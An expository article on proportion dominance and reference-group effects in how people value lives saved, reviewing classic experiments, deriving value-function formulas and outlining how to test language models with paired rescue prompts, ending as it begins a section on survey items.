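# Proportion dominance and reference-group effects in how language models value lives saved

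## How people value the same lives saved when more are at risk

Proportion dominance is the tendency to judge a rescue more by the share of people at risk it saves than by the number it saves. Someone who judges this way prefers saving 100 people out of 200 to saving 100 out of 100,000, and may even prefer it to saving 110 out of 100,000. Psychologists documented the tendency in the 1990s with questionnaires about refugees, diseases and road deaths. Researchers have since put similar questions to language models.

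The reference group is everyone at risk, N people, of whom a rescue saves s. A reference-group effect is a change in the value of saving the same s lives when only N changes. The usual direction of that change is called psychophysical numbing, in which saving s lives seems worth less as N grows. The name comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation follows physical stimuli, where the same added light is easy to see in a dim room but not in a bright one. Authors use these terms almost interchangeably with proportion dominance, but that is strictly a stronger claim, that the share saved matters more than the number saved. Someone who finds a rescue slightly less valuable in a larger disaster shows numbing, yet may still care far more about the number than the share.

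### Refugee camps and research grants

In 1994 more than a million Rwandans fled into neighbouring Zaire, where many fell ill with cholera. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) based an experiment in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* on this crisis. They asked 54 students to imagine being an official of a small developing country and to consider four programmes. One would create jobs, one would repair roads, and two would bring clean water to refugees. The two water programmes would each save 4,500 lives and differed only in the size of the camp, which held 11,000 people in one case and 250,000 in the other.

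The students rated each water programme against the jobs programme and the roads programme in turn, on a scale from −6 to +6, with positive numbers favouring the refugees. The small camp averaged +0.45 and the large camp −0.20. The gap is modest on a 13-point scale, but on average the students slightly preferred saving 4,500 lives to domestic spending when the camp was small, and slightly preferred domestic spending when it was large. Only at the end did the questionnaire ask them to compare the camps directly and say where it was better to save the lives. About 44% said the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% said the larger. Even the 22 students who called the two equal had earlier rated the small camp's programme higher (0.93 against 0.41), though with so few people that difference just missed the usual threshold of significance.

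Fears that scarce water would start a riot in a huge camp, or that the refugees would soon catch cholera again, do not seem to explain why students favored the smaller camp. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, and several of them used it to argue for the larger camp. A second study tested these explanations better. Its 162 students read eight scenarios, one at a time, about sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day. The plane would raise the share of the water need that aid covered by 45 percentage points in a camp of 11,000 and by 2 points in a camp of 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. If riots or reinfection had worried them, they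 should have rated the plane lowest for a large camp with almost no other aid, but the drop from small to large camps was just as big when other donors already covered 93% of the need.

Only 60% of these students correctly understood that the plane would save about the same number of people in either camp. The analysis excluded the 17% who thought it would save many more in the small camp but kept the 23% who thought it would save many more in the large camp, which gave them a reason to prefer the large one.

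In a third study, 165 students imagined chairing a charity with $10 million to award. They read about three diseases that had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people the year before, and stated the minimum number of lives a new treatment for each would have to save to merit the grant. For 65% of the students, this number rose with the death toll, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives. Those medians imply a value of about $1,100 per life for the disease with the lowest death toll and $100 for the one with the highest. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases. Their median was 100 lives, which implies a much higher value of $100,000 per life.

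The median demand was 9,000 lives for the smallest disease, or 60% of its victims, and 100,000 for the largest, or about a third. Only 16 of the 165 students asked for the same percentage throughout. Most (91) gave answers between a pure count and a pure proportion, asking for more lives but a smaller percentage as the number of victims rose. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggest that such people start from a percentage that sounds reasonable for the smallest disease and then lower it for larger ones.

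### Traffic deaths with a movable denominator

The reference group often depends on how deaths are described, since the same deaths can be counted as part of a street, a city or a country. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) used this in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* to study why the public spends far more to save one known person, such as a child trapped in a well, than to prevent the deaths of strangers who can't be named in advance. One possible explanation was the proportion of the group saved, because a known victim is a reference group of one and a rescue saves the whole group.

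At Pittsburgh's airport, 121 adults each read one of three versions of a proposal to build barriers and a footbridge at an intersection where cars killed two pedestrians a year. The project and the two deaths stayed the same, but the text described the deaths as 2 of the 4 people who died in accidents at that intersection, 2 of the 112 who died in southwestern Pennsylvania, or 2 of the 1,700 who died in the whole state. Respondents rated the project's priority from one to ten, and the researchers subtracted each person's average rating across all the questions. The means were 0.66, 0.19 and −0.25. Priority fell as the reference group grew, as expected, but the test across the three versions reached significance only at the .06 level. Later papers often cite the contrast between 2 of 4 and 2 of 112 without that caveat.

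Their other study provides firmer evidence. One safety programme would prevent all 25 yearly deaths at a single highway interchange, and another would prevent 25 of the 50,000 yearly traffic deaths in the United States. Of 86 people who rated the two with other questions in between, 51% rated the interchange programme higher, 15% rated the national programme higher, and 34% rated them equally. Another 41 people saw both together and could answer "equally important". Again 51% favoured the interchange programme, while 7% favoured the national one. Jenni and Loewenstein inferred that people deliberately consider the share of deaths prevented, since people comparing the two directly could see that both would save the same number of lives. They also acknowledged that ending all deaths at one place may simply sound more effective, more believable or better value.

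### When the higher share means fewer survivors

When both rescues save the same number of people, choosing the smaller group doesn't reduce the number of lives saved. The preference is harder to defend when the rescue that saves a higher percentage saves fewer people. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, calls the equal-number version the weak form of the effect and the unequal version the strong form. How researchers ask the question also matters. In separate evaluation, each person judges one option, and researchers compare the answers of different groups of participants. In joint evaluation, each person sees both options and rates them or divides money between them. A forced choice also shows both options but requires the person to pick one.

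Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had already tried a strong form of this with the students acting as charity chairs. After the grant question, the students ranked three treatments, which would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000, and 20,000 of 290,000. In this ranking, 60% went by lives saved, 16% went by percentage, and the rest gave mixed orders. That is a large shift from the grant question, where 65% had demanded more lives saved when the disease killed more people. But two things had changed at once. The students saw the treatments together, and they learned how many lives each would save, whereas before they had known only how many people the disease killed.

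*Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) made the numbers saved by the two options much closer. In one scenario, someone has released anthrax over two cities, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. Treatment would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in the first city (75%) or 230 of the 920 in the second (25%). Nine other scenarios had the same structure, but only two of them, about a war zone and a refugee camp, concerned human lives. The others were about things such as jobs, otters and songbirds.

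In half of the scenarios, the 44 students in the first study judged one programme at a time. Their willingness to support a programme averaged 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the reference group was small and 0.76 when it was large, although the large-group programme always saved slightly more people. Of the 44 students, 34 showed this difference. In the other scenarios they saw both programmes and marked how strongly they preferred one, and 48% of these answers leaned towards the programme that saved a higher share. Bartels did not ask them to choose a programme, so it is unknown how many would have saved the 225 and how many the 230. His second study used a scale from 0 (full preference for saving more people) to 1 (full preference for saving a higher share), and the scenarios about human lives averaged 0.37. The average student therefore leaned towards saving more people, and citations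 of this work as showing a preference for saving 225 of 300 overstate its findings.

In that second study, 70 students also saw each problem reduced to two statements after they had answered, for instance that one programme saves 75% of those at risk rather than 25%, and that the other saves 5 more people. They rated how much each fact should count and how much it had counted. On a 0-to-1 scale, the difference in lives scored 0.74 for importance and the difference in percentages 0.52, and 49 of the 70 gave more weight to lives. Students who had leaned furthest towards the share also tended to say that the number should have influenced them more than it did, or the share less. Bartels reads this as people recognising their own mistake. That is fair up to a point, since the students thought the share should matter less than the number, but its score of 0.52 suggests that few thought it irrelevant.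 In a third study, of 54 students, the scores were closer, at 0.64 for lives and 0.52 for percentages.

The third study selected students with extreme scores on a questionnaire about thinking styles. Those who said they relied on intuition leaned more towards the share saved (0.52) than those who said they enjoyed analysis (0.34). A fourth study found the same tendency with money and time instead of lives. When students had to make two savings equally attractive, about two thirds of the answers to a question about term papers matched percentages, treating four hours saved on a ten-hour paper as equal to two hours saved on a five-hour one.

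Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether careless thinkers or numerate ones are more prone to the effect. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, suspected that the answer depends on whether choosing the higher proportion means saving fewer lives. In his first experiment, 100 psychology students worked through several problems. In one, they decided which of two burning houses should get the only fire engine. It could save all 10 people in the small house or some of the 100 people in the big house, which was 10 people for half the students and 11 for the other half. Students chose the higher proportion in 62% of problems when both options saved the same number, and in 35% when it meant saving one fewer life.

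Students who gave up the extra life to save a higher proportion showed signs of haste. They answered faster (a correlation of −0.39 between such choices and response time) and did worse at a separate game, in which they tried to draw a red ball from one of two trays and the tray with more red balls sometimes had worse odds. Their results in the game are evidence against the idea that they simply like proportions, because paying attention to proportions would have helped them. When the two houses offered equal numbers of survivors, neither response time nor performance in the game predicted the choice.

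A second experiment, with 104 online participants, found a similar pattern. People who chose to save a higher share but a smaller number scored lower on tests of reflective thinking (a correlation of −0.26) and numerical skill (−0.20). These correlations are modest and do not establish that hurried thinking causes the choice. Participants made this choice in 52% of problems, but only one of the five problems counted in that figure involved human lives. The others concerned songbirds, otters, fish and factory jobs, and Bartels had suspected that people see an animal population as a single mass and a human one as separate individuals.

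The best evidence with human patients and larger samples comes from two experiments by Erlandsson, with 872 and 778 usable participants. He did not preregister these two, though he preregistered half of the ten experiments in the paper. Participants read about medical projects that each cost $100,000 and raised a patient's chance of survival from 20% to 80%. In the weak form, one project treated 6 of 6 patients in need and the other treated 6 of 100. In the strong form, the first project treated 4 of 4 (first experiment) or 4 of 5 (second experiment), and the other again treated 6 of 100. Ratings ran from 0 to 100. The table lists the high-share project first and the two experiments in order.

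| How participants answered | Same number treated | Fewer treated by the high-share project |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation, mean rating | 79 v 44; 78 v 50 | 73 v 44; 74 v 50 |
| Joint evaluation, mean rating | 80 v 57; 83 v 54 | 80 v 63; 70 v 58 |
| Joint evaluation, division of money (%) | 68 v 32; 66 v 34 | 54 v 46; 51 v 49 |
| Forced choice of the high-share project | 84%; 77% | 46%; 38% |

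The weak form, a preference for saving a larger share when the number of survivors is the same, is large however researchers ask the question. When people rated projects separately, those who read about a project treating four patients rated it more than 20 points higher than others rated a project treating six. Seeing the projects together cut that gap by about half. When participants divided money between the projects, they split it roughly evenly, and when they had to choose one, the high-share project no longer had a majority. Neither result differs reliably from an even split, and a substantial minority still chose to treat fewer patients. Mata calls the sensitivity to shares "widely replicated", which is true for separate evaluation and for equal numbers of survivors. The willingness to save fewer lives for a better percentage is much less stable.

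### Why a share weighs so much

One explanation is that a bare number is hard to judge. Without something to compare it with, most people can say only that saving 150 lives is good. A percentage has a minimum and a maximum, so anyone can tell that 98% is nearly the best possible. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who took part in the refugee-camp work, tested this idea with colleagues in an experiment described in *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015). Different groups judged an airport-safety measure that would save either 150 lives or 98% of 150 lives. The second measure got more support, although it would save only 147 people. Versions that saved 95%, 90% and 85% of the 150 got progressively less support, but each still got more than the plain 150. This experiment kept the size of the danger the same and varied whether people saw a percentage, whereas the refugee-camp work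 varied whether the 4,500 refugees were in a small or a large camp.

Researchers call this property of an attribute its evaluability. Evaluability explains the right-hand column of the table well. A reader who sees only one number cannot tell whether four patients are many, but anyone who sees four next to six can, so the percentage influences them less. It explains the interchange and the 25 national deaths less well, because people saw that the numbers were equal and half of them still preferred the full rescue. They may have used the percentage as a tie-breaker, or taken it as a sign that the programme works.

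The other explanation is that help can feel like a drop in the bucket, when a real benefit seems too small to bother with next to a vast need. Erlandsson reports that in earlier experiments the perceived impact of the help accounted for the effect, as people saw projects that helped a smaller share of those in need as less effective. Västfjäll and colleagues studied the feelings involved and distinguish their result from the drop-in-the-bucket effect. In their first experiment, 94 Swedish students had just earned 70 kronor and could give some of it to a starving child. Those who read about one child gave 26.5 kronor on average, and those who read about two children, only one of whom would get the help, gave 20.2. The gift could reach half of the children, so it can hardly have looked negligible, yet donations were still lower.

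Their explanation is that sadness about the child out of reach mixes with the "warm glow", the pleasure of giving, and dilutes it. In an online experiment, 543 Americans rated the glow they expected from helping one child on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating fell from 54.9 when that child appeared alone to 50.8 beside one child they could not help and 47.1 beside six. Replacing the six children with abstract shapes did not lower the glow. Unpleasant pictures unrelated to the group at risk, including one of a shark, lowered it about as much as the children did. The differences are small, and not every comparison fits the explanation. Participants who could help two children but not a third expected slightly more glow (60.4) than those who saw only the two (55.8), though this difference could be due to chance. All but the first of these experiments measured expected feelings, not gifts.

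If percentages sway people because bare numbers are hard to judge, a clear comparison of the numbers should weaken the effect, and it does weaken the strong form. If bad feeling about the people left behind causes the effect, comparison should weaken it less, and Västfjäll and colleagues did find that the glow still dropped when the same participants rated all the cases in turn. Both processes may operate in people. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) still says, as he did in the 1990s, that people protect a single endangered life vigorously but value that life less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy.

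### Putting the same questions to a language model

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. To produce text, it draws one of these, adds it to the passage and repeats. The passage a person supplies is the prompt. A prompt that describes one camp and asks for a rating reproduces separate evaluation, provided that each question starts a new conversation, because earlier questions and answers otherwise remain part of the prompt. A prompt that describes both camps gives joint evaluation, and an instruction to reply only "A" or "B" gives a forced choice. Because the draws involve chance, the same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers usually repeat it many times and report the average or the share of each answer. The repeats show how much one model's answers vary, so they are not equivalent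 to a sample of different people. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow requests, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. An instruction-tuned model will normally return a rating when asked for one. A base model may instead continue with another survey question, so researchers tend to write the item as an unfinished questionnaire that stops where the answer belongs.

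## Absolute, relative and loss-based value functions

Interpreting a model's rating of one camp, or its choice between two, requires knowing which answers each way of valuing lives would produce. A value function makes those answers exact by turning the number of people saved, s, and the number at risk, N, into a single number for how good the rescue is. Three families of value functions can each account for some of the human results. Two of them give less value to saving the same number of people when more are at risk, but for different reasons.

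### Three families of formula

An absolute value function depends on the number saved alone:

V = s^α

The exponent α sets how quickly value grows with s. If α is 1, every life adds the same amount. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues defend this linear version as the right standard in most circumstances. They infer from it that neither the number of people left unsaved nor the order of rescue should matter, so the first 100 people saved count for as much as the last 100. If α is below 1, each further life adds less than the one before. With α = 0.5, saving 400 people is worth only twice as much as saving 100.

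The curved value function comes from psychophysics. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it reaches a fixed percentage of its original level, and Gustav Fechner proposed a logarithmic law of sensation. S. S. Stevens later found that a power law, which raises the stimulus to a fixed exponent, better fits loudness, brightness and even the value of money. Slovic and others applied the power law to wars and found that their perceived size grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. At that exponent, a war that kills nine times as many people seems about twice as large. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, who report the result, say three times as large, which would require an exponent of 0.5. When people read the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, making perceived size almost proportional to the number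 of deaths.

A mixed value function adds the size of the reference group:

V = s^α × N^(−β)

Here β sets how quickly value falls as N grows. If β is 0, value doesn't depend on N and the formula is absolute. If β equals α, the formula becomes (s/N)^α, a relative value function, because only the share matters. The ratio β/α runs from 0 for a pure count to 1 for a pure proportion. Rewriting the formula as s^(α−β) × (s/N)^β separates the effect of the number from the effect of the share. The share has the larger exponent when β/α is above 0.5, which gives a numerical definition of proportion dominance in the strict sense, but any β above 0 produces psychophysical numbing.

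Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe the mixture in words, as the answers of people who seem to combine a number rule with a proportion rule. In *A Ratio-Difference Theory of Choice*, Mahmoudi, Pingle and Wuthisatian (2022) propose a similar theory for decisions in general, in which people weigh both ratios and differences.

A loss-based value function contains no share at all, yet N still matters:

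V = v(N) − v(N − s)

The function v measures how bad a number of deaths seems, and the value of a rescue is the badness it removes. If v is concave, each further death adds less badness than the last. Cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 then removes more badness than cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000, an example from Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. If v is the square root, the first rescue has a value of 13.1 and the second has a value of 1.6.

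This idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of choice under uncertainty, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe its value function as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. Because the function is convex for losses, it flattens as they grow, so v, which measures the size of the loss, is concave.

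Prospect theory also yields an absolute function. If the reference point is that everyone dies, each person saved is a gain, and the value of the rescue is a concave function of s that does not depend on N. Slovic relies on this version when he says that people would hardly feel a difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues rely on the loss version. Both call the result psychophysical numbing, although the gain version predicts no reference-group effect. Which version applies may depend on the wording of the question, since "4,500 people will be saved" suggests a gain and "deaths will fall from 11,000 to 6,500" suggests a smaller loss.

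### The refugee camps worked through

The two water programmes from the refugee-camp experiment each save 4,500 people, in camps of 11,000 and 250,000. The table gives each rule's value for both programmes. Each rule has its own units, so only the ratio in the last column can be compared between rows.

| Rule | Camp of 11,000 | Camp of 250,000 | Small camp ÷ large camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, α = 1 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1 |
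| Mixed, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 1,774 | 1,298 | 1.37 |
| Pure proportion, α = β = 1 | 0.409 | 0.018 | 22.7 |
| Loss-based, v the square root | 24.3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

In the mixed rule the ratio is (250,000/11,000)^β whatever α is, so even a β of 0.1 makes the small camp worth about 37% more. The loss-based ratio depends on how curved v is. It is almost 10 with the exponent of 0.32 from the study of wars and about 1.03 with the exponent of 0.99. The students' higher ratings for the small camp rule out the absolute rule for the group as a whole, but they do not show how large the effect is, because a preference scale has no known relation to the ratio of two values.

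The experiment with the water-purifying plane is a sharper test because it also varied how much of the need other donors already met. The plane's 1,500 people made up 45% of the need in a small camp and 2% in a large one, so about 3,300 people were in need in the small camp and 75,000 in the large. Under the mixed rule, with N as everyone in need, earlier aid should make no difference. Under the loss-based rule it should make a large difference, because the plane then prevents the last deaths rather than the first. With the square root, the plane's value in the small camp rises from 15.4 when donors had met 5% of the need to 27.9 at 50%. In the large camp it rises from 2.8 at 5% to 11.2 at 93%.

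The students rated the plane higher when earlier aid was high (5.73 against 5.27 on a scale from 0 to 8). Camp size changed the same ratings by 1.92 points, about four times as much, whereas the loss-based rule predicts that earlier aid should matter roughly three quarters as much as camp size, whatever the exponent of v. Earlier aid also barely changed the decision to send the plane (77% against 75%). The direction of earlier aid's effect supports the loss-based rule, but most of the effect of camp size needs another explanation.

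### What a choice between two rescues reveals

A choice in which the higher share means fewer survivors puts a bound on β/α. Let option 1 save s₁ of N₁ people and option 2 save slightly more, s₂, from a larger group, N₂. Under the mixed rule, option 1 has the higher value when

β/α > ln(s₂/s₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the anthrax scenario that Bartels used, with 225 of 300 against 230 of 920, the numerator is 0.022 and the denominator 1.121, so the choice flips once β/α exceeds about 0.02. Someone who gives the size of the group a fortieth of the weight of the number saved should already choose the 225. The item therefore picks up almost any sensitivity to N and shows very little about its strength. The fire-engine problem from Mata, 10 of 10 against 11 of 100, flips at 0.04, and Erlandsson's comparison of 4 of 4 patients with 6 of 100 flips at 0.13.

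Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked the students acting as charity chairs to rank three treatments, which would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000 and 20,000 of 290,000. Under the mixed rule, ranking them by lives saved, as 60% did, requires a β/α below 0.17, and ranking them by percentage saved, as 16% did, requires one above 0.48. Another 14% gave one of two orders that fit values in between, and the remaining 10% gave orders that the mixed rule cannot produce. The loss-based rule with a square-root v gives the treatments values of 51.8, 19.2 and 18.9, so it ranks them by percentage. It would produce the order most students chose only if v were nearly straight, with an exponent above about 0.85.

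The grant question measures the ratio more directly. All three of a person's answers describe treatments that just merit the same $10 million, so they should have equal value. Setting s^α × N^(−β) equal to a constant and taking logarithms gives

ln s = constant + (β/α) × ln N

The slope of the answers is therefore β/α. An absolute rule predicts a slope of 0, because the number of lives required would be the same for every disease, and a purely proportional rule predicts 1. The median answers rose from 9,000 lives for the disease that killed 15,000 to 100,000 for the one that killed 290,000. The slope between these two points is ln(100,000/9,000) / ln(290,000/15,000) = 2.41/2.96, or about 0.81. The middle disease falls close to the same line.

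The 0.81 comes from medians that leave out the 28% of students who gave the same number for all three diseases and so have a slope of exactly 0. The loss-based rule also fits these medians just as well, and three medians are not enough to choose between the formulas. If v is the fourth root, the loss-based rule predicts that a person who demands 9,000 lives for the smallest disease will demand about 61,000 for the middle one and 98,000 for the largest. The mixed rule with 0.81 predicts 61,000 and 99,000, and the students' medians were 60,000 and 100,000.

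A β/α of 0.81 also implies a ranking in order of percentage, which few of the students gave. The ratio changed with the question, so it describes how a person answers in a particular format. A model's ratio could change in the same way, so any single figure for it should be reported with the format that produced it.

### Four tests that separate the families

Each family responds differently when one quantity changes and another stays constant. The table shows the factor by which a rescue's value changes in four such tests. The first three start with 100 people saved out of 1,000. The absolute rule has α = 0.5, the mixed rule has α = 1 and β = 0.5, the pure proportion rule has α = β = 1, and the loss-based rule uses the square root.

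| Change | Absolute | Mixed | Pure proportion | Loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N from 1,000 to 10,000, s fixed at 100 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| s from 100 to 200, N fixed at 1,000 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Both doubled, to 200 of 2,000 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| s from 900 to 1,000, N fixed at 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.46 |

Raising N with s fixed detects a reference-group effect. Most of the human experiments did this. In one from *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (Baron, 1997), participants would pay less for government medical insurance against a disease when more of its patients were incurable, although the number who could be cured stayed the same. Doubling both numbers isolates a pure proportion rule, the only one of these four under which the value stays the same. A loss-based rule could give the same result if v were logarithmic, as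 in Fechner's law, because ln N − ln(N − s) depends only on s/N.

The mixed and loss-based columns are almost the same in the first three rows because s is small next to N. In that case, a loss-based rule with exponent γ gives a value close to γ × s × N^(γ−1), which is a mixed rule with α = 1 and β = 1 − γ. Experiments in which only a few per cent of a large group are saved therefore cannot distinguish the two rules.

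The loss-based and relative value functions diverge near full rescue. If loss is the square root of the number of deaths and 100 people are at risk, the first person saved is worth 0.05 and the last is worth 1. The clearest comparison keeps the number saved fixed and adds one person who cannot be saved. Going from 25 of 25 to 25 of 26 cuts the loss-based value by 18%, the pure proportion by 4% and the mixed rule with β = 0.5 by 2%. Jenni and Loewenstein compared 25 of 25 with 25 of 50,000, where every rule except the absolute one predicts a preference for the full rescue.

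Bartels gives a real case of heavy spending on the last fraction of a problem. After a parasite in Milwaukee's water made many people ill in 1993, the city allocated $89 million to improvements, including an increase in the share of the parasite its plants removed from about 99% to 99.999%. Under a linear rule, removing the final 1% is worth about a hundredth as much as removing the first 99%, and under the square root about a ninth as much. But the case is weak evidence for a curved v, because the outbreak had just shown that the remaining 1% could do serious harm.

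### Why the number at risk has to vary

If prompts state only that a programme will save s people, a model's valuations cannot show that it values lives relatively, even if they flatten as s grows. β cannot be estimated from data in which N never appears.

A reader who is not told N may also supply one, and the most natural guess is often that everyone at risk is saved. Jenni and Loewenstein make a similar point about known victims. If 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly, but once a plane with 120 people aboard has crashed, they are 120 out of 120. When N equals s, the mixed rule becomes s^(α−β), so the curve depends only on the difference between the exponents. An absolute rule with α = 0.5, a mixed rule with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and a loss-based rule with the square root then give identical answers, with 400 lives worth twice as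 much as 100. A purely proportional rule would value every such rescue equally, because each one saves 100% of the people at risk.

Prompts that state N can separate α from β only if N varies, and not in fixed proportion to s. If every prompt has 10,000 people at risk, N^(−β) is a constant, and the curve gives α but not β. If every programme saves a tenth of the people at risk, the curve gives only α − β. Prompts that state only a percentage leave out the number of lives. Baron found that people would pay the same for a reduction in risk whether he described it as a percentage or as a number of lives, even though they knew that some of the risks were more common than others. An answer to a percentage-only prompt therefore shows little about how many lives the reader had in mind.

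*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* separates a response that only levels off as victims multiply from one that falls, and lists sensitivity to the proportion helped as evidence of the fall. The formulas give a reason to treat levelling off and sensitivity to proportion separately, since α controls the curvature in s and β controls the reference-group effect. Some results fit neither exponent. Slovic reports that people gave more to treat one child with cancer than to treat a group of eight, although the total needed was the same. The function s^α cannot produce that result with a positive α, because its value never falls as s grows.

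### A small grid of prompts

To estimate both exponents, a design has to vary s and N independently. The smallest convenient design crosses three values of s (100, 200 and 400) with three of N (400, 800 and 8,000), which makes nine rescues. Each cell gives the share saved and, in brackets, the loss-based value calculated with the square root.

| People saved | Of 400 at risk | Of 800 at risk | Of 8,000 at risk |
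|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% (2.7) | 12.5% (1.8) | 1.25% (0.6) |
| 200 | 50% (5.9) | 25% (3.8) | 2.5% (1.1) |
| 400 | 100% (20.0) | 50% (8.3) | 5% (2.3) |

The grid contains all four tests. Only N changes along a row, and only s changes down a column. Both double between 100 of 400 and 200 of 800, and the bottom left cell is a full rescue.

The nine rescues form 36 pairs. A prompt might read: "Programme A will save 200 of 800 people who will otherwise die. Programme B will save 400 of 8,000 people who will otherwise die. Both cost the same. Reply A or B." The phrase "who will otherwise die" matters because the size of a refugee camp, for example, includes healthy people and so doesn't give the number at risk. In nine pairs the number saved is the same, and in another nine the number at risk is the same. In a further nine, one programme saves more people from a smaller group, so it ranks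 higher under every rule, and a model that picks the other has probably misread the prompt. In the last nine, one programme saves more people but from a larger group, which gives it the lower share in six of them. The flipping points for these nine pairs run from 0.23 to 2, all far above 0.02, so the grid also needs a few items with lower flipping points, such as 225 of 300 against 230 of 920, 10 of 10 against 11 of 100, and 4 of 5 against 6 of 100, which flips at 0.14.

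With these three additions there are 39 pairs. Presenting each in both orders and asking each version 20 times gives 1,560 answers.

### From answers to exponents

To estimate exponents from choices, a researcher needs an assumption about how values become answers. The logit choice rule is the usual one, and in this setting it says that the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = V_A / (V_A + V_B)

If A is worth twice as much as B, the model picks A two thirds of the time. Putting the mixed formula into this rule and taking logarithms gives a logistic regression with two predictors:

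ln[P(A)/P(B)] = c + α × ln(s_A/s_B) − β × ln(N_A/N_B)

The constant c captures any tendency to choose whichever programme comes first. The coefficient on the ratio of lives saved estimates α, and the coefficient on the ratio of people at risk, with its sign reversed, estimates β. Both estimates are larger for a model that chooses more consistently. The ratio β/α does not depend on consistency, so it can be compared between models.

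This example uses invented percentages to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model has no bias toward the first option and prefers saving 100 of 400 to saving 100 of 8,000 in 80% of its answers. Then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and dividing by ln 20 = 3.00 gives β = 0.46. If it also prefers 200 of 800 to 100 of 800 in 94% of its answers, then ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.75, and dividing by ln 2 = 0.69 gives α = 3.97. The ratio β/α is 0.12. The mixed rule predicts that the model will prefer 400 of 8,000 to 200 of 800 about 84% of the time. If the real figure is far from that, the formula is wrong for that model.

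Under the same rule, answers to a single item reveal little about whether a model weighs proportions. A model with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores the reference group, would choose 225 of 300 over 230 of 920 in 49.5% of its answers, because 225 and 230 are nearly equal. With α = 10 and β = 0, it would do so in 44.5%. A model that splits evenly on this item may therefore ignore proportions. Only a clear majority for 225 of 300 would indicate that it gives them weight. With α = 10 and β = 1, for example, the model would choose that option in 71% of its answers.

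A model may also give the same answer to a prompt all 20 times. If its choices then follow one consistent order, the regression has no finite solution, because larger coefficients always fit better. The points where its choices flip still bound β/α. For example, a model that always takes 4 of 5 over 6 of 100 and always takes 400 of 8,000 over 200 of 400 has a β/α between 0.14 and 0.23. Some developers also let users read the probabilities a model assigns to "A" and "B" before it draws one. A researcher can then regress the logarithm of their ratio on the same two predictors without repeating any prompt.

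To test the loss-based family, the researcher replaces the two predictors with a single one, ln V_A − ln V_B, where V = N^γ − (N − s)^γ, and estimates γ together with a multiplier for noise. Both models then have two parameters apart from c, so their fits can be compared directly. The cell for 400 of 400 best distinguishes them. With γ = 0.5, the loss-based rule makes it worth 2.4 times as much as 400 of 800, whereas a mixed rule with β = 0.5 makes it worth only 1.4 times as much. A sharp preference for the full rescue could also mean that the language model favours 100%. Adding 400 of 401 would help to separate the two explanations, since the loss-based value drops by only about 5% but the rescue is no longer 100%.

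The grid also works for separate evaluation, where the researcher regresses the model's ratings of the nine cells on ln s and ln N. Ratings can have a ceiling effect. If a model scores every rescue 9 or 10 out of 10, there is almost no variation to explain, and both exponents will look close to zero. The grant question avoids this because the answer is a number of lives, with no top score. A researcher can ask the question with several different death tolls and regress the logarithm of the answer on ln N, which gives a slope of β/α.

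The average slope can still mislead. When Bartels asked students to make two savings equally attractive, 32% of the answers about shop rebates and 36% of those about a lawsuit matched the percentages exactly, and many others matched the absolute amounts. If a model gave the same number of lives for every death toll in half of its conversations and the same percentage in the other half, its average slope would be 0.5, even though the slope in each conversation was either 0 or 1.

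## Language models given the proportion items of human surveys

Researchers have had language models answer two survey questions that psychologists use to measure proportion dominance. The researchers gave each model a real person's answers to hundreds of other questions and told it to reply as that person would, which makes the model a digital twin. The two questions test whether a rescue gets a higher rating when the text describes it with a percentage. They cannot detect a reference-group effect because they keep the number of people at risk constant.

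### Two thousand people and their twins

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 American adults in four waves in early 2025. They started with 2,509 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept those who finished every wave. These participants spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. The researchers set aside 17 tasks (16 well-known experiments on biased judgement and a pricing study) to test the twins, which are language models meant to answer as each participant would. In the fourth wave, two weeks after the third, participants repeated the same versions of all 17 tasks.

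To make a twin, the researchers turned a person's remaining answers into a long text and put it in a model's prompt, with an instruction to answer new questions as that person. Their main run used GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with its temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. At zero the model always picks the most probable word, so the twins' answers varied because their prompts described different people.

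An answer scored 1 if it matched the person's own and 0 if it was as far away as the scale allowed. GPT-4.1-mini twins averaged 71.7%, and people who repeated the tasks two to four weeks later averaged 81.7%. Toubia and colleagues present the twins' average as about 88% of this human benchmark, but random guessing scores 59.2%, or 72% of the benchmark. The twins' average was a little over halfway from random guessing to the human benchmark.

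### A fire extinguisher and a seatbelt

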